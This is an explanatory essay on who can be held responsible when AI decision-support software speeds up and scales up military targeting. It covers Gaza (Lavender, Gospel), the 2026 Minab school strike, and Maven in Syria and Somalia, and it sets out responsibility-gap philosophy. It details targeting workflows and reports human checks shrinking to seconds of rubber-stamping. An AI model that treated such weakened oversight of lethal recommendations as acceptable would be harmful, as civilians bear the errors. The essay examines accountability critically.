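# Who can be responsible when AI speeds up and scales up military targeting

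## What is a targeting loop, and what changes when it is sped up and scaled up?

Military targeting is the process of choosing what or whom to attack, choosing a means of attack for each target, and checking what the attack achieved. Staffs repeat the process throughout an operation, and the results of each round shape the next, so soldiers call it a targeting cycle or, more loosely, a loop. Over the past decade, several armed forces have added AI to this process. Their software picks out vehicles in satellite images, marks people whose behaviour resembles that of suspected fighters, and suggests which aircraft should carry out a strike. A person usually still approves each attack. How meaningful that approval is depends on how much other people decided beforehand and on what the person approving had the time and means to find out.

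### The targeting cycle

Militaries divide the cycle slightly differently. For US forces, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out six phases. First, the joint force commander, who leads the forces from all the services in an operation, sets the objectives, the priorities among targets and the criteria for identifying them, and decides who else may approve targets. Second, intelligence analysts and targeting specialists build a file on each candidate target, and operations staff check it against the commander's guidance and the law. Third, specialists work out which weapons would have the intended effect and how much they would harm nearby civilians. Fourth, the commander approves, amends or rejects the resulting list. Fifth, units plan and carry out the attacks. Sixth, analysts assess the damage and recommend whether to attack again.

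NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) is more explicit about who can approve attacks. A board chaired by the commander or a delegate validates each target, with support from intelligence staff, operations staff and a legal adviser. The lawyer's role is advisory, and commanders remain responsible for targeting. A commander with authority to approve attacks may delegate that authority to a lower level if the operation plan allows. The "commander" of a given strike, meaning the person with authority to order it or to set the rules under which others approve it, may therefore be a general or someone of much lower rank.

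This process suits targets that staff have known about for months, such as a bridge or a barracks. For targets that appear suddenly, US forces use a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Planned targets also go through these steps, but mostly to confirm decisions people have already made.

| Step | What happens | Who acts | Where AI enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors detect something that may be a target | Intelligence staff who direct drones, satellites and other sensors | Image-recognition software marks objects; other software compares a person's data with that of suspected fighters |
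| Fix | Staff confirm what it is and exactly where it is | Intelligence analysts | Software combines feeds from many sensors on one map |
| Track | Staff follow its movements | Sensor crews and analysts | Software sends an alert when, for example, a person's phone reaches a given place |
| Target | Staff check it against the commander's criteria, the law and the list of protected sites, estimate civilian harm and choose a weapon; someone with authority decides | Operations staff, weapons specialists and legal advisers; the commander or a delegate | Software ranks the available aircraft and weapons, and may help to estimate harm |
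| Engage | A unit receives the order and attacks, checking the target's identity until the end | The attacking unit and its controllers | The same software can carry the order |
| Assess | Analysts judge the damage | Intelligence and operations staff | Software looks for damage in new images |

The fourth step matters most. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say it can take a long time because it has so many requirements to satisfy. They also say that where civilians may die, the decision to strike may not rest "solely" on "a mechanistic or numeric process". For urgent targets, however, they advise doing as much of the coordinating and deciding as possible in advance. The need for speed was moving decisions earlier in the cycle well before anyone added machine learning.

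AI is used more in some phases of the cycle than in others. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), a comparison for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun judge that its use in setting overall goals is still more aspiration than fact, but they find it already in use or close to it from the drawing up of target lists onward. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a map on which a yellow box appears around each object the software has detected. The user picks an object, compares the aircraft or other weapons in range by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all on the same screen. Analysts remain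 responsible for confirming the software's labels, which the explainer calls quick and straightforward.

### Advice, autonomy and the "loop" labels

Maven is an AI decision-support system, meaning software that proposes, ranks or locates targets, or estimates harm, for a person who decides. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish the two by what the person decides. The user of an autonomous weapon makes a general decision in advance, such as what type of target to attack, and the weapon applies it to particular cases. With decision support, the particular decision stays with the operator, who reviews the output and accepts, changes or rejects it. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter therefore attacks unless something prevents it, while the same mistake by advisory software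 kills no one until a person believes the output and acts on it.

Advisory software may be less safe than it sounds. Militaries have used simple versions for decades, such as a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and anyone can check that calculation. Newer systems find statistical patterns in large amounts of data, and users often cannot follow how an input led to an output. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) cautions against the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens a person's judgement, when it may weaken it. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) draws on reports from Gaza and argues that such systems now help identify, select and nominate targets. An operator at the end of that process chooses from a list that other people or software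 drew up.

The human role is usually described by its position relative to the loop. A person is *in* the loop if the machine cannot attack until that person acts, *on* the loop if it attacks unless the person stops it, and *out of* the loop if nobody can step in once it is running. These labels provide little information about control, and the same equipment can change labels when its setting changes. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system. In manual mode, the operator engages the target that the system has selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it independently.

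A bigger problem is that the labels describe only the last step of the cycle. Two operators can both be in the loop even though one has watched a building on video for a week and the other sees only a name, a score and a button, and cannot tell whether the proposal is wrong. An operator on the loop who has four seconds to stop a missile is in practice out of it. Conversely, a commander who releases an autonomous weapon for one hour, against warships only, over an empty stretch of sea, may have more say over who dies than an officer who signs two hundred recommendations in a shift. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, describe operators as "not removed but repositioned", left to ratify outputs instead of examining the intelligence behind them. This is why there are calls for *meaningful* human control, which would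 let a person understand, judge and change what a system does, not merely approve it.

Official rules still rely on the distinction between weapons and advice. A US Department of Defense directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the government itself treats "appropriate" as a flexible term, with no fixed level. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so purely advisory software would seem to fall outside it. States met in Geneva in November 2026 and could not agree even to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that they settled for elaborating "an instrument" of uncertain legal status. A draft US defence bill would go further than the directive.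 Its sections on autonomous weapons and military AI would have commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That wording does not specify which person would be responsible or what he or she would need to know.

### Speed and scale

AI speeds up the cycle, which leaves less time for each decision, and scales it up, which gives each person more decisions to make. People often confuse these two changes. An air-defence crew facing a single incoming missile has to decide quickly, but about only one target. A small staff with ten thousand target files to clear by the end of the year has many decisions to make, though no single file is urgent.

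Whether faster targeting software gives people more time to think depends on how their commanders use the time it saves. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was founding director of the project behind Maven, told an interviewer in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. CSIS quotes the remark as a measure of the problem Maven fixed. Taken literally, it means that an hour's work on a target included less than two minutes of analysis. If software did all the gathering and the number of targets stayed the same, the analyst would have about 58 more minutes for judgement. If the same analyst now had to get through 33 targets an hour, each target would still get less than two minutes of analysis.

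The best-known evidence on scale comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys to crises at short notice and refined Maven through a series of exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps, with about 20 staff, matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the war in Iraq that began in 2003. That cell is widely considered the most efficient in US military history.

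The exercises behind this result ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets with no civilians nearby, and the comparison covers performance and headcount but not how often either cell picked the wrong target. The result is also about scale, but *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) turns it into a claim about speed, citing the same brief for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target. Joe O'Callaghan, the officer who led Maven's development at the corps, gave a more modest figure. He said on a podcast that the system let staff plan an operation the size of the Iraq War with a tenth of the manpower, according to Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff*, which relays an investigation by *The Economist*. Planning a war is a different task from running an urgent-targets cell, so both figures may be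 right.

Army leaders want to go further. Probasco describes a vision in which firing units make a thousand high-quality decisions an hour, counting targets they dismiss as well as targets they choose. If twenty people shared that work, each decision would get an average of 72 seconds of one person's time, which would have to cover checking, legal advice and any disagreement. With two thousand people, the average would be two hours. Probasco does not say how many people would share the work, and quick dismissals would leave more time for hard cases.

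Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the 2026 war with Iran, gave the official position in March of that year. He said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI turns processes that took hours or days into ones that take seconds, in a statement reproduced by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Both claims can be true, but the statement doesn't make clear whether the time is saved in gathering data or in deciding what to shoot.

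### Three legal duties and four kinds of responsibility

International humanitarian law, the law that governs how wars are fought, places three duties on those who plan and order attacks.

*Distinction* requires them to direct attacks only at military objects and fighters, and never at civilian objects or at civilians who are not taking a direct part in the fighting. In doubtful cases, NATO's doctrine presumes that a normally civilian object is civilian, but the United States has entered a formal reservation denying that customary law contains any such presumption, for objects or for persons.

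*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm its planners expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. It sets no fixed number of permissible deaths. Software can estimate casualties, but NATO's doctrine treats such estimates as an aid to the commander's judgement, not a replacement for it.

The duty to take *precautions in attack* requires a force to do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians, and to call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, given the information reasonably available. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for checking cannot then use lack of time as an excuse.

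The word "responsible" is more ambiguous than any of these terms. Suppose an operator accepts a proposal to bomb a warehouse, and the strike kills a family who turn out to have been living there. The pilot, the operator, the analyst who wrote the file and the engineers who trained the software all helped to *cause* the deaths. Fewer of them had a *duty* to find out who was inside. The commander certainly did, and the operator probably did. A person is *blameworthy* only for a failing they could have avoided, which requires that they knew of the danger or had a fair chance to discover it. *Legal liability* depends on what a court can establish under a particular rule, and a state may be liable even when no individual deserves blame. Someone can therefore be responsible in only one of these senses. The pilot, for example, may well have helped to cause the deaths without being responsible in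 any other sense. When deaths call for someone to answer for them but nobody meets the conditions for doing so, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap.

A decision point is a moment at which an identifiable person can change who or what will be attacked. On paper the targeting cycle has many, from the first guidance to the last check before a weapon leaves the aircraft. The question is at which of these points a person can still be responsible for the result, meaning that they deserve blame or bear liability for it and were not just one of its many causes. An operator who has 72 seconds and a score, but no access to the evidence behind the score, can hardly make a decision about the attack. The commander who weeks earlier set the score above which the software would propose someone as a target had the time and power to change the outcome, but did not yet have a particular person in view.

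## What have AI-supported strikes shown so far?

Most of what the public knows about AI in targeting comes from a few cases. Israeli soldiers have told journalists how their units used software to list buildings and people in Gaza. In Iran, an American missile hit a primary school on the first day of a campaign in which US forces relied on Maven. US forces had already used early versions of Maven for years in Syria and Somalia. Armed forces disclose little about these cases, and Nadibaidze and colleagues, who reviewed the reporting on Gaza and on Maven, caution that they could not independently verify the accounts.

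### Gaza, from October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas and its allies attacked Israel, killing more than 1,100 people and taking more than 240 hostages. In the war that followed, the Israeli military reportedly used three AI decision-support systems together. Gospel, called Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender proposes people. It scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how many characteristics they shared with known militants, Fortune (2024) reports, and at one point its list held as many as 37,000 names. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing phone or address could raise a person's score, according to a *Washington Post* investigation that the NZ Herald republished. Where's Daddy tracked people on the list and alerted the army when they entered their family homes, according to the original investigation, which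 Green Social Thought reposted.

The best-known figure about these systems, a jump from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military. In November 2023, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* quoted it from an interview he had given. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) wrongly credits it to anonymous insiders. Kochavi was comparing an 11-day war in 2021 with lean years in which staff had found only 50 new targets in Gaza. Sustained for a full year, 100 targets a day would be a 730-fold increase. But in December 2022 he told a conference that the military now found as many targets in a month as it once did in a year, which is a twelvefold increase.

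Counts of actual strikes are more reliable evidence. The Israeli military says it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, or about 430 a day, compared with about 135 a day in the 2021 war and 100 to 125 a day in the 2014 war. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that in those earlier wars the air force ran out of targets with military value within a few weeks. It did not run out in 2023, and the military credited Gospel with producing targets "at a fast pace".

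All three systems left the decision to people, and the main dispute is over how much those people did. One source who had worked in the military's targeting division told the magazine that "there is no time to delve deep into the target" and that staff felt "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". In April 2024 the magazine's reporter Yuval Abraham published a second investigation, on Lavender. He reported that staff checked samples of its list by hand for the first two weeks of the war and stopped once a sample had proved 90 per cent accurate. Officers then had sweeping approval to adopt the list and did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. The claim that a check took "20 seconds" comes from a single source (Longreads, 2024). That source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and used the time to confirm that the target was a man. Common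 Dreams quotes a source called B., who may or may not be the same person, as saying "just a few seconds".

Confirming that a target is male will catch a woman listed by mistake, but it cannot distinguish a fighter from a male civil defence worker. Fortune reports that the data used to train Lavender included some civil defence workers. If the 90 per cent accuracy found in the sample held for the whole list of 37,000, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. Amoroso and colleagues treat that error rate as known and argue that Israel accepted the near-certainty of attacking people it had no right to attack. Their legal argument depends on what the 90 per cent measured, and because the military has not published the sample, outsiders cannot tell whom the checkers counted as a militant.

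The military rejects this account. In June 2024 it called Gospel and Lavender "merely tools that help intelligence analysts cross-reference existing intelligence sources" and said that human analysts always identify the targets. It told the *Post* that the tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians and made the process more accurate.

The *Post*'s own account, from December 2024, draws on more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and falls between the two. Before the war, they said, analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it. A prediction from Lavender needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support it. When the war began, the military cut that to one. Some poorly trained soldiers in the division responsible for Gaza attacked people without corroborating Lavender's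 predictions, and at times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. Yet the *Post* also reports that vetting a target could take from three minutes to five hours, far longer than 20 seconds.

There is good reason to doubt that 20 seconds was typical. The *Post* reports that about 300 soldiers worked in the targeting centre early in the war, around the clock. If 50 of them were checking targets at any time, they would have had 1,200 hours a day between them, or nearly three hours for each of the 430 targets that Israel struck daily. Even if they examined ten candidates for every one struck, they would have had about 17 minutes for each. Perhaps the 20 seconds covered only a last look before the strike, after others had built the file. If not, commanders let some checks be much shorter than their staff had time for. Amoroso and colleagues favour the second explanation and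 call it induced time pressure, a shortage of time that a force creates for itself.

Nadibaidze and colleagues mention another way to reconcile the accounts. Some analysts think the military built Lavender as an intelligence database for looking up persons of interest, as its denial implies, but that units used it to validate targets. If so, the military described Lavender's design accurately but not its use. According to *+972 and Local Call*, a profile by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, Abraham has said that the sources include whistleblowers and also people who talk openly because they think everything in the war is justified. People in the second group had little reason to make the checks sound worse than they were.

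It is even harder to tell how many civilians died because the software was wrong, since commanders had also changed how many bystanders a strike could kill. Under a directive such as "Collateral Damage 5", one source told +972 Magazine, staff could attack any target with five or fewer predicted civilian deaths in its file. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military, told the *Post* that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant. The Israeli group Breaking the Silence, which collects soldiers' testimony, says it rose to about 15 for a low-level one. At that ratio, a strike could hit the person Lavender had identified and still kill a whole family within the approved limit. The military says its assessments follow the law.

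The reporting also does not usually connect a score to a particular strike. On 10 October 2023 the air force bombed an apartment building in the Sheikh Radwan neighbourhood of Gaza City and killed 40 people. Amnesty International found that a Hamas member lived on an upper floor but was out at the time. That fits the claim in the Lavender investigation that bombs sometimes hit homes when the target was not there, but +972 Magazine does not say whether any of the three systems contributed to this strike.

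The most senior person to step down in the *Post*'s account was Yossi Sariel, who championed Gospel as head of the intelligence unit that built it. He announced his resignation in September 2024 after criticism of the failure to foresee the Hamas attack, not over AI-supported strikes. South Africa's genocide case at the International Court of Justice raises the question of whether software made crucial bombing decisions in Gaza, but that court hears disputes between states, so its judgment cannot hold an individual officer liable.

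### Iran, 2026

In February 2024, Maven helped US forces find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria, according to Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of the US command for the Middle East. Moore added that people had double-checked its recommendations. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets there in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

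A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but staffs may not have had to make decisions at that rate, because they could have approved fixed sites such as naval bases before the war. The figure combines those sites with any targets the software found after the fighting began, so it doesn't show how many new decisions were needed each day. For example, a force that had prepared 900 of the thousand targets beforehand would have had 100 new decisions to make that day.

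On the first day, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed at least 168 people, including over 100 children under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Livingstone (2026) in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*. The school was fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images shows that a wall separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016.

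The mistake could have come from relying on a file older than the wall. Such a file would have been more than nine years out of date, and the school would have looked like one more building on a military base. A Tomahawk normally flies to coordinates that planners enter before launch. So unless the missile went astray, the error was already in the plan when the ship fired, and someone with recent images could have found it.

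US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, Newsweek reports. Each explanation would make different people responsible. Outdated intelligence would implicate the people who had to keep it current and those who had to check it before use. Over-reliance on AI would implicate the operators who trusted the output and the commanders who set a pace that left them little choice. Ignored warnings would be the most damaging for any individual, because someone would have gone ahead despite being told of the danger. The explanations may also overlap. Maven's screen shows blue boxes around places that forces must not strike, as Nadibaidze and colleagues describe. But a box can appear only if someone has recorded the place as protected, and operators may trust outdated intelligence because it looks as current as the rest of the live map.

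It is not clear whether Maven proposed the school as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time of the strike. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, The Next Web reported.

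Nobody has yet answered publicly for the strike. The Pentagon opened an inquiry but had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, nearly nine months after the strike. In September, witnesses at a congressional hearing warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If Admiral Cooper was right that humans always make the final decision on what to shoot, then someone approved the strike on the school. The Pentagon has not said who that was or what information was on that person's screen.

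### Early Maven in Syria and Somalia

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to search drone video with software. Until then, analysts had watched the video by eye. That December, the Pentagon sent the software to Iraq and Syria, and to an airbase in Somalia, where US forces were fighting the militant group al-Shabaab. Much of what is known about its early use emerged only in 2026, in the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

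In one episode in the book, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019. Three farm labourers were driving home from an olive press about 300 metres away. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that most US surveillance was trained on the compound, and that Maven detected a vehicle human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters killed two of the men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third, Barakat, lost his right arm.

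The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection didn't show whether the men inside were a threat. Maven had helped with the first step of the targeting cycle, *find*. The people on the operation had to decide, in the middle of a raid, what the vehicle was and whether anyone could lawfully attack it. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. For about seven years, the survivor and the reporters who took up his case had no way of knowing that software had found the vehicle.

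The evidence from Somalia is closer to a statistical test. Airwars, which tracks civilian deaths from military action, and the news site The Intercept compared the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. Deaths per strike is calculated from the first two rows. The other figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of their analysis.

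| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. If the average number of deaths per strike had stayed the same, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The proportion of harmful strikes also rose, from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31). This rise is less certain, because with numbers that small, chance alone would produce a gap of this size about one time in four.

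The rules for strikes in Somalia had also changed in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. Until then, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. President Trump designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened those rules and let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes.

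Looser rules could explain the whole increase. Officers who no longer need near certainty can strike more often, and a larger proportion of their strikes is likely to hit civilians, which is the pattern in the table. The dates make it harder to separate the effect of the rules from that of Maven. The "before" period includes nine months under the new rules, so if commanders used their new freedom at once, the comparison understates the rules' effect. If they took months to adjust, the effect would appear in the "after" period and could be mistaken for Maven's. Monthly counts would help separate the two. A rise that began in spring 2017 and then levelled off would suggest that the rules were responsible, while a second jump in early 2018 would suggest that Maven, or something else new at the time, had added to the increase.

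Even monthly counts would not establish AI's role, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The Intercept itself calls it "nigh impossible" to establish that role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. Maven and the looser rules may well have reinforced each other, since finding more candidate targets matters more when officers may strike more of them. Maven was unreliable at first. Manson reports that the earliest models detected objects correctly less than 30 per cent of the time in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. But Somalia was hardly new terrain for them, because the Pentagon had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known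 wars.

The death counts are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a range of 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, counting only incidents with reasonably good evidence. The four years in the comparison alone total at least 104, which is above the low end of that range, so the comparison apparently includes weaker claims too. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes*, which looks at data from around 2023, raises the concern that Airwars credits some strikes by other forces to the United States. This could distort the comparison if the share of such strikes changed from 2015 to 2019, though a constant share would inflate both columns without creating the difference between them.

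The Somalia figures do not support the claim by advocates of AI targeting that it makes strikes more accurate and spares civilians. However, the toll under looser rules might have been even higher without Maven.

The US military acknowledges far less harm. It has confirmed five civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007. At least two of them came from a strike at El Burr on 1 April 2018, which Airwars (2018) lists as killing up to four civilians, including a woman and a child. US Africa Command denied any civilian deaths there for a year before admitting them. Pulitzer Center (2023) describes what seems to be the same strike, in which a team operating under the loosened rules mistook a woman and a child for a man. Nobody was held accountable. Neither account mentions AI. When Airwars and The Intercept asked Palantir about their findings on Somalia, a spokesperson said Maven's technology was critical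 to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Their article includes no response from the Pentagon.

### Who could have known better?

As far as anyone has reported, a person approved the attack in each of these cases. It is much less clear whether that person could have discovered the mistake. In Gaza, an analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the senior commanders who received the reports did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official told the *Post*, adding that even the person preparing the report may not have known the difference. The commanders had the authority to stop a strike but lacked the information they needed to judge it. Some analysts could check that information, but by several accounts their superiors did not require them to do so.

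At Minab, satellite images had shown for at least nine years that the building was a school. Someone on the American side could have known this, and if the reports of warnings are right, someone did. It is still unknown whether that person helped approve the target or could reach those who did. At Barisha, nobody could have told from the detection alone who was in the vehicle. The ground commander might have learned more by watching it for longer, but only the unpublished review could show whether there was time for that during the raid.

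By contrast, the people who loosened the rules in Gaza and Somalia had time to think and could foresee that more civilians would die, even though they could not have known which ones.

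## What must be true of a person before a strike is theirs to answer for?

A person can help cause a death without being to blame for it. Philosophers usually explain the difference with two conditions that go back to Aristotle. The person must have had *control* over what they did and must have *known* what they were doing. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) applies both conditions to people who use machines. They are responsible only if they know the particular facts surrounding the action, can freely form a decision, and can choose among suitable alternatives in light of those facts.

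The soldiers who reviewed targets in Gaza had formal control because they could reject a proposal, but it is harder to establish what they knew. An analyst who approves a name on a list knows that he is approving an attack on a suspected militant. If the man is actually a civil defence worker, the analyst doesn't know that he is approving an attack on one, and that is the description that matters morally. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, takes this point from Baum and colleagues, who hold that people are responsible for a decision only if they are in a position to know what they are deciding under the relevant descriptions.

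### Culpable ignorance

A person can be "in a position to know" something without knowing it. Someone who did not know but should have found out may still be to blame, and philosophers call this culpable ignorance.

Suppose an officer approved the strike on the school in Minab because his file predated the wall between the school and a naval base, and so showed the school as one of the base's buildings. (The Pentagon has not said how the strike was approved.) He is to blame for not knowing it was a school if he had a reason to check the date of the images, could have got newer ones, had time to look at them, and would have recognised a school in them. On most views, he is then also to blame for at least part of what followed. If newer images never reached his level, the blame lies with whoever had the job of keeping the file current.

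Philosophers disagree about when ignorance is culpable. On a strict view, it is culpable only if it results from something the person did knowing it was wrong, such as skipping a check he knew he should do. On a looser view, it is enough that a competent person in the same job would have noticed what he missed. An analyst in a unit where everyone approves names within seconds may never have knowingly done wrong. If so, the strict view excuses him and blames only those who saw that the checks had stopped working and let them continue. The looser view can blame him too, but only if competent analysts would have behaved differently under the same workload, which is hard to establish if they all behaved alike.

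The officers who adopted Lavender's list could not tell which names were mistakes, but if they believed the result of their own sample, they knew the list contained thousands of them. So ignorance does not excuse them for running the risk of targeting people by mistake. They would need an argument that it was right to run that risk.

A person can also be to blame for someone else's ignorance. If the Israeli military relaxed its rule on corroborating Lavender's predictions, as the *Post* reported, whoever made that change may have known exactly what its effects would be, even though it left others ignorant.

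### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias argues that when an ordinary machine causes harm, there is always someone to hold responsible, except in pure accidents, whose losses society shares. The operator can learn from a manual, written or implied, how the machine will behave. By using the machine as the manual describes, the operator takes over control from the manufacturer and accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

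Matthias argues that learning machines upset this arrangement. A conventional programmer writes every instruction and can inspect it later. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its makers can only feed it test cases and watch the output. If it continues to learn in use, its behaviour also comes to depend on surroundings its makers never saw, and errors are part of how it learns. The makers therefore cannot predict what it will do in a given case or write a manual that would give the operator control, so neither the makers nor the operator has enough control to be responsible. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept harms for which it can justly blame no one.

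Matthias considers having an expert check each output of a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images, but dismisses this remedy in a footnote. The program is meant for places that have no expert, and if every machine could have one, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". This does not hold for military decision support, because armies have experts and still want software that finds more candidate targets than the experts could. But Matthias also says that supervision is impossible when the machine has more information than the supervisor or works too fast to follow. A reviewer who sees a score but not the evidence behind it is in much the same position.

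Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to war and adds the moral premise that an army fights justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He regards this as the least respect we owe an enemy, and thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for a death and the reasons for it. He then imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asks who could be held responsible.

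Sparrow thinks the programmers are not to blame if they warned the buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. Even if they gave no warning, a machine that learns and chooses for itself can depart from its programming, and he thinks that blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. A commander could answer for the machine's strikes as an artillery officer answers for shells that land off target, but Sparrow thinks this holds only as long as "autonomous" means no more than "unpredictable". Once the machine really chooses its own targets, the commander would be taking the blame for choices he did not control. The remaining candidate is the machine, which no one can punish unless it can suffer in a way that people find morally compelling. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control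 but too immature to bear responsibility. He concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame, and that armies should not use them.

The argument depends on a very strong sense of "choose". The machines Sparrow describes act on something like their own beliefs and values, and revise them. Software that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants does not do this, and Sparrow accepts that the artillery comparison still fits existing weapons. He also accepts that human approval of every attack would avoid the dilemma for a time, although he expects combat to become too fast for it. But he thinks a version of the problem arises even when a person makes the final decision. His example is a fighter pilot whose display marks other aircraft as friend or foe. If the pilot shoots down a friendly aircraft because the display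 was wrong, it is unclear whether it is fair to blame the pilot.

When software only advises, the person who decides is more likely to lack knowledge than control. Kozlovski shows this with a story adapted from Baum and colleagues. Herbert, a personnel manager, rejects a job applicant, April, because an accredited hiring system advised against her. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to think it isn't. He is not to blame for the discrimination, he cannot explain why the system advised against April, and the decision does not reflect his values. Kozlovski lists Lavender and Maven among decision-support systems of this general type. But Herbert's innocence depends on his reasons for trusting the system. If he learned that one recommendation in ten was wrong and went on accepting them all, he could no longer say he had no reason to check.

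### Finding someone to answer

Critics of the gap argument have looked for someone who meets the conditions after all, or who could agree to answer without meeting them.

The most natural candidates for responsibility are the people who chose to deploy the system. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, imagines a ship's defensive gun that must engage 1,000 targets in five seconds while an operator holds down a button. The operator is in the loop but cannot judge any individual target. Simpson argues that holding her liable for mistakes would be exploitative and would conveniently let the military avoid answering as an institution. On this view, responsibility rests mainly with those who authorise the system and regulate its use. This works well for general features of advisory software, such as its error rate, because the people who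 approve it can demand test results and take months to study them.

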